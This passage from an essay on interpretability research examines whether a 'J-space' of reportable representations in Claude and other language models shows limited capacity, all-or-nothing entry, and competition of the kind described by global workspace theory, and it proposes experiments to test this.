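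A more accurate lens might also change the numbers. Yan and colleagues found that a small fraction of position pairs accounts for most of the sensitivity that the lens averages. When they used only the 10 to 20 per cent of positions with the strongest effects, the lens was better at finding the correct intermediate concepts.

Evidence from models other than Claude also supports the main findings. In the external commentary, Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, reproduced the core claims on the open model Qwen 3.6 27B but was less sure of the structural details. Hugging Face's explainer *J-Space* also reproduces a small example on an open model. The capacity results are structural, so these replications support the J-space's role in report and reasoning more strongly than the capacity figures of 25, six, and one or two. The studies by Yan and Ostrow and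 their colleagues examine what the lens measures, not how many ideas a model can hold.

### A limit at each position

These counts are for a single token position, because each position's residual stream has its own J-space. If "shark" is missing from the J-space at the tenth comma, it may have been present at the first, and attention heads can retrieve what earlier layers stored there. Gurnee and colleagues therefore describe the model's workspace as limited but its access to the past as unlimited. This may be why such a small J-space doesn't produce the consistent dual-task failures seen in people.

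The limit should matter most when a model has to produce and combine several new results within one forward pass, because looking things up doesn't help there. When Opus 4.5 was asked for (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the top of the J-lens ranking was first 21, then 42 about eight layers later, and 49 only in the final layers. Each result could replace the one before. A harder test would require many separate results to be available at once at the same position, without letting the model write any down. If accuracy fell sharply once there were more results than the J-space holds, and recovered when the model could write them out, the small capacity would limit the model's thinking and not only what the lens can show.

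## Whether representations compete to enter the reportable set

Contents compete for places in the J-space only if one enters less often because another has become stronger. A small J-space does not prove that this happens. The length of a line stayed out of Claude's J-space until a question required it, but nothing suggests that another content had kept it out. It may simply not have been needed before then.

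### Half France, half China

Gurnee and colleagues tested how the model chooses between two contents by giving it a word that does not exist. Instead of looking up the embedding of one country, they fed in a mixture of two:

mixed embedding = (1 − α) × embedding of B + α × embedding of A

As α goes from 0 to 1, the input changes gradually from B to A. The researchers used 16 pairs of countries in 40 ordinary sentences, such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", and recorded the residual stream at the mixed word across the layers.

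In each layer, they then drew a line from the stream for pure B to the stream for pure A, and measured how far along it the mixed stream lay:

share of A = (mixed − pure B) · (pure A − pure B) / |pure A − pure B|²

If the two pure streams are 10 units apart and the mixed one lies 3 units along the line from B, the share is 0.3. This measure does not use the J-lens, so flaws in the lens can't explain the result.

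In the early layers, the share roughly followed the mixture. From about 38 per cent of the model's depth, the share stayed near 0 or near 1 and jumped between them at some threshold value of α. The J-lens readings changed at the same depth. In somewhat earlier layers, the lens showed a country only if the input was fairly pure, but from that depth on it showed one of the two countries even for the most ambiguous mixtures.

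In an appendix, Gurnee and colleagues measured how abrupt the jump is by the change in α needed to raise the share from 0.1 to 0.9. If the share equalled α, the change needed would be 0.8. The change actually needed fell steeply between 21 and 42 per cent of the model's depth. They measured it separately for the part of the stream along the two countries' J-lens directions and for what remained after removing the 16 strongest J-lens directions. The J-space part switched somewhat more abruptly and reached its sharpest point earlier.

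They also looked at individual sentences, as Sergent and colleagues had done with individual trials of faint vowels. For each pair of countries, they took the mixture that was most ambiguous on average. In the early layers, the shares clustered around 0.5. About halfway through the model, the share in the J-space part was near 0 or 1 in most sentences, while the share in the rest of the stream was still often near 0.5. By the middle of the workspace band, the shares in both had split into two clusters, more clearly in the J-space part.

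The two clusters resemble the vowel ratings but have a different origin. A person can hear a faint vowel on one trial and miss it on the next, whereas a model produces practically the same activations every time it processes the same input, so the clusters come from differences between sentences. Suppose each sentence has its own threshold, spread evenly between α = 0.4 and α = 0.6, and each jump spans a range of 0.05. At α = 0.5, only a quarter of the sentences would be in the middle of a jump, and the rest would already be on one side of it. Abrupt switching should therefore produce two clusters anyway, so they add little separate evidence.

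The losing country also disappears more thoroughly than the theory would suggest. In Marti and colleagues' experiment, visual areas kept processing a target that the person missed. In Claude, the rest of the stream eventually settles on the same country as the J-space, so the losing country largely fades from that position, though the early layers' stored keys and values still contain traces of it. The J-space part may settle first and cause the rest to follow, which would somewhat resemble the self-amplifying activity of ignition. Or earlier layers may determine both, since the switching begins to sharpen well before the workspace band. Researchers could test this by holding the J-space part at an even mixture and checking whether the rest still splits.

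### Committing to an interpretation

The jump is probably not unique to Claude. Gurnee and colleagues cite earlier work by Janiak and colleagues, who gradually changed one input into another and found that middle-layer representations stay stable within a region and change sharply at its boundary. Janiak and colleagues found these regions without the J-lens.

Stable regions make the jump more credible as a fact about transformers, but they also suggest an explanation that doesn't involve a workspace. Hänni and colleagues showed that a deep network computing with overlapping features needs layers that correct small errors. A layer that pulls a slightly distorted "France" back to "France" might also pull in a mixture that is 70 per cent "France". Training text never contains a blend of two countries' tokens, so it is sensible to treat the mixture as a damaged version of a real word. This correction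 would be useful even in a stream with unlimited room. Backour's result that training causes most of the collapse of mixed words fits this explanation and a learned competition equally well.

Erik Hoel argues in *Anthropic runs like Wile E. Coyote into the brick wall of consciousness* (The Intrinsic Perspective) that what the researchers compare to ignition is just the point where the model commits to an interpretation, and that ambiguous inputs were bound to reveal such a point. A program that sorts photos into cats and dogs also has to commit somewhere, and nobody thinks it needs a workspace to do so.

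Hoel is right that the jump alone is weak evidence for ignition. But his reading does not explain why the model settles on one country a third of the way through its layers, where the lens becomes readable, when it could have represented both countries almost until the output. This match in depth needs to be confirmed in other models, particularly because Hoel doubts that open models have the same sharp bands. Neel Nanda's partial replication on Qwen 3.6 27B, in the external commentary, does not include the ambiguous-input test.

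Nanda's group applied the J-lens to Qwen as it read text that was ambiguous in the ordinary way. When an unexpected line break followed what looked like a line of prose, the lens showed Chinese tokens for "what does it mean", and shortly afterwards "song" or "poem". When the group steered the model away from these tokens, the model missed puns and rhymes more often. Nanda calls the results preliminary, and they come from a few hand-picked prompts. If they hold up, a model can represent the question of what kind of text it is reading before it represents an answer. The jump between countries would then be typical of identifying a single word, but not of everything that enters the J-space.

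### What a test of ignition would look like

Dehaene and Naccache write that ignition in the J-space "remains to be fully demonstrated". In their theory, a content is either in the workspace or out of it, though its intensity can vary once it is in. Its entry should depend on whether other contents have already taken up the limited capacity.

A proposed test is to show an image-processing model the same picture at many levels of contrast. If the J-space has ignition, the picture's content should be absent from it at low contrast and appear suddenly as contrast increases, while activity in earlier layers rises steadily. At the threshold, the content should appear fully on some runs and not at all on others. Because repeated runs on an identical picture would give the same result, the experimenter would have to add slightly different visual noise each time.

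Gurnee and colleagues added the experiment with mixed countries after Dehaene and Naccache had written their first draft. It is close to this proposal, but the weights of the two countries always add up to one, so there is always something to see, whereas a faint picture may produce no content at all. The experiment therefore tests how the model chooses between candidates, but not whether a lone candidate can be too weak to enter the reportable set.

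A text version of the proposed test could mix one country with a neutral filler word, which would also provide a comparison that the existing experiment lacks. If China enters the J-space when the mixture is 40 per cent China and 60 per cent filler, but not when it is 40 per cent China and 60 per cent France, then France kept China out. If China enters in neither case, 40 per cent was too little. The filler is necessary because normalisation would scale a weak embedding on its own back up to nearly full length.

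Gurnee and colleagues mention one other sign of all-or-nothing entry. When sparse autoencoder features that align with the J-space are active, they are more strongly active than other features, but in the later part of the workspace band they are active less often. Ignition would produce this pattern, but so would a difference in subject matter. For example, the concept of a limit is relevant to far fewer texts than punctuation or word endings are, so a feature for it would be active less often.

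### Two tasks in the same sentence

Dehaene and Naccache also propose testing competition directly by asking the model to hold two concepts in mind at once. If the concepts compete for a limited workspace, one should hinder the other, as in human dual-task experiments.

Gurnee and colleagues report a version of this in another appendix. The model copies a fixed sentence about an old painting. At the same time, it has to concentrate either on two concepts, such as citrus fruits and farm animals, or on one concept and the calculation 3² − 2. The model doesn't mention these extra tasks in its output, so the researchers use the J-lens to look for them at the words it copies.

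When both tasks involved concepts, words for fruits and animals alternated in the lens at "ook", a piece of "crookedly", and neither appeared at "on". When one task was a concept and the other a calculation, the fruits appeared at "ook" and the answer, seven, at "on". To see how general this was, the researchers took the tokens where a word for one task was among the top ten lens words and calculated how often a word for the other was there too. For comparison, they paired tasks from separate prompts, each of which gave the model only one task.

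| Extra tasks | Together at a token | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Two concepts | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| A concept and a calculation | 0.09 | 0.29 |

Two concepts shared a token about as often as expected if they were independent, but a concept and a calculated answer did so only about a third as often as expected. Most contents still appeared in the lens output at some point in the sentence. The largest drop was for the calculation, whose answer reached the top five lens words at some point in 95 per cent of trials when it was the only extra task and in 72 per cent when the model also had to think of a concept.

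This is the best evidence so far that unrelated contents can exclude each other in the J-space, because fruit and arithmetic are not two readings of the same word. But three features of the experiment weaken this evidence.

A calculation could push "lemon" out of the top ten even if the lemon direction is as strong as before. It brings in words such as "arithmetic", "nine", "seven", "answer" and "equals", which could move "lemon" down to twelfth place. Two concepts did fit in the list together, so the ranking doesn't always exclude one of them, but a calculation may fill more of the list than a second concept does. Measuring the strength of each direction as well as its rank would show whether the lemon direction weakened or was only outranked.

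The comparison also comes from single-task prompts. If doing two tasks makes the answer appear at fewer tokens overall, the answer and the fruits will appear together at fewer tokens, even if the model isn't keeping them apart. The fall from 95 to 72 per cent suggests that this happened to some extent.

The prompt names the concepts, fruits and animals, but the model has to calculate the answer, seven. In related experiments, mentioning a concept was enough to put it in the J-space on most trials, and an instruction to concentrate on it added only a little. Holding fruits and animals may therefore take very little computation, so the difference could come from calculating seven rather than from the number of contents. Dehaene and Naccache take the moderate loss as a sign of limited capacity, but they think it is unclear whether the limit resembles the human one.

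In the earlier word lists, a few colour words were enough to clear animals from the J-space. Here, fruits and animals can stay there together when the instruction asks for both, so the J-space has room for two categories. When the subject changes to colours, the model probably drops animals because the text is no longer about them.

The copied sentence in this experiment has many tokens, each with its own J-space, so the tasks could alternate from token to token. A good follow-up would shorten the sentence. If contents compete for places, the losses should grow as the number of tokens falls, and they should also appear with two concepts when there is only one token.

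### The same property, in or out

What enters the J-space depends on the task. Gurnee and colleagues gave the model the same short passage after two different questions, one asking for the next word and the other for a property of the passage, such as its tense or the part of speech of the next word. When a passage called for an adjective, the model answered the next-word question with "unacceptable", but "adjective" did not appear among the top lens words. When the question was about the part of speech, "adjective" and similar words appeared at three positions in the same passage. The pattern was the same for dialect, tone and grammatical number. The model's next words always fit the property, such as "colour" in a passage with British spelling, so it was using the information either way.

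Something can enter the reportable set even when the model doesn't need to name it. When the researchers asked for the first letter of a line's spelled-out length, such as F for forty-six, the model never output a number, yet numbers appeared at more positions than when they asked for the length itself.

A property can be strongly represented elsewhere in the stream without entering the J-space. The researchers built a detector for each of several properties, using only the part of the stream outside the J-space. A sentence in the past tense raised the tense detector's output by six standard deviations, while the word "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. Conversely, when the prompt asked the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was written in Python, "python" rose by several standard deviations in the lens, but the detector for real Python code hardly moved.

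A very active content can stay outside the J-space while an imagined one enters it. This does not fit a contest decided only by level of activation, the main factor in Baars's account, and fits selection by relevance better. However, the word "past" may not be the same content as the tense information the model uses when it writes. The question may cause the model to produce a new representation, a name for the property, rather than admit an existing one. In that case, "past" was absent under the other question because the model had not produced it, rather than because it had lost a competition.

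The model also has imperfect control over which concepts enter the J-space. Telling it that a concept was irrelevant kept the concept out fairly well, but when it was told not to think about a concept, the concept appeared there about as often as when it was just mentioned. Nanda had moderate success reproducing the effect of such instructions on Qwen, but was surprised that they work at all and has no good explanation for how they do.

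Training also influences which of the many things a model could represent about a text reach the J-space. In one prompt, a user has taken 8,000 milligrams of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and says that all the pain is gone. At the word "is", the finished model's lens showed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". With a normal dose of 1,000 milligrams, it showed "safely" and "safe". Before the model was trained as an assistant, the lens showed "pain", "now" and "feels" for both doses.

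### A set, a stream or a workspace

Gurnee and colleagues suspect that something like attentional selection determines which representations enter the J-space, but they say they have not found the mechanism. Butlin and colleagues explain why this gap matters by distinguishing three claims. The weakest is that a model has a privileged set, meaning that some of its representations are available for report and reasoning. A stronger claim is that it has a privileged stream, in which these representations also form a connected whole. The strongest is that it has a full workspace, in which such a stream links specialised modules and broadcasts the same contents to all of them.

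The members of a set can all share an ability without affecting one another's membership. A stream has limited room, like a small lift, so whether something can enter depends on what is already there.

Butlin and colleagues think the evidence for a privileged set is strong. They are not yet convinced that there is a stream, because the J-lens picks out directions that influence future words, and directions chosen this way are likely to have wide effects even if each acts through a separate mechanism. Similar effects are therefore poor evidence of a common mechanism. A stream would need shared mechanisms, above all for entry. If the same mechanism admits contents of every kind, and everything already in the stream affects what it admits, then the contents belong together in a way that a shared ability to influence words can't establish.

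Gurnee and colleagues switched off the attention heads that best copy J-lens directions and measured how many of the top 25 lens words survived in ordinary text. In the layers where the effect was largest, 67 per cent survived, compared with 86 per cent when they switched off the same number of random heads. The model's most likely next word changed at only 5 per cent of positions, against 2 per cent for random heads. Some contents evidently enter the reportable set through these shared heads, but two thirds of the words survived without them, so contents also enter by other routes. The result does not show whether carrying one content prevents the heads from carrying another.

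There is better evidence that present contents influence later ones, since replacing "spider" with "ant" changed the number of legs in the answer. Butlin and colleagues accept this as a sign of a stream, but say it doesn't show that present contents act as a whole on later ones. Any chain of reasoning would behave this way. In a stream, an unrelated content at the same position might also affect whether the number enters the reportable set.

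### Two readings or two subjects

When a word can only be one country, even a model with enormous capacity would have to select either France or China, as with the house and the face in binocular rivalry. But France and a sum can both be present without contradiction, so if one excludes the other, the likely reason is that they need the same limited resource.

Inhibition between two particular contents would not settle whether representations compete to enter the reportable set either, as the suppression of repeated names in GPT-2 showed. In one of the few experiments where a J-space content suppresses a word, it suppresses its own name. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude sentences that hint at something without naming it, such as one about croissants and the Louvre, and asked for a country that the sentence does *not* describe. Removing the direction for "France" in the early part of the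 workspace band made the model about five times as likely to answer "France" by mistake, but barely affected its ability to name France when asked to. Having "France" in the J-space therefore helps the model avoid saying it, but doesn't keep other contents out of the J-space.

Researchers could test for competition directly, because they can already add a J-lens direction at any position with a chosen strength. They could strengthen "orange" while the model is also representing "horse" and "seven", and measure how strong the other two directions are in that layer and later ones. Normalisation alone should hardly weaken the others, because it acts on the whole stream. If 25 equal contents make up a tenth of the stream's squared length, roughly the J-space's largest share in Claude, doubling "orange" makes the stream only about 0.6 per cent longer, and normalisation weakens each of the others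 by about the same percentage in the next component's input. If only "lemon" and other fruits weaken more than that, related contents compete with each other in many small groups within the J-space. If "horse" and "seven" also weaken more than that, and the one that matters less to the task weakens first, then unrelated contents compete for the same limited space.
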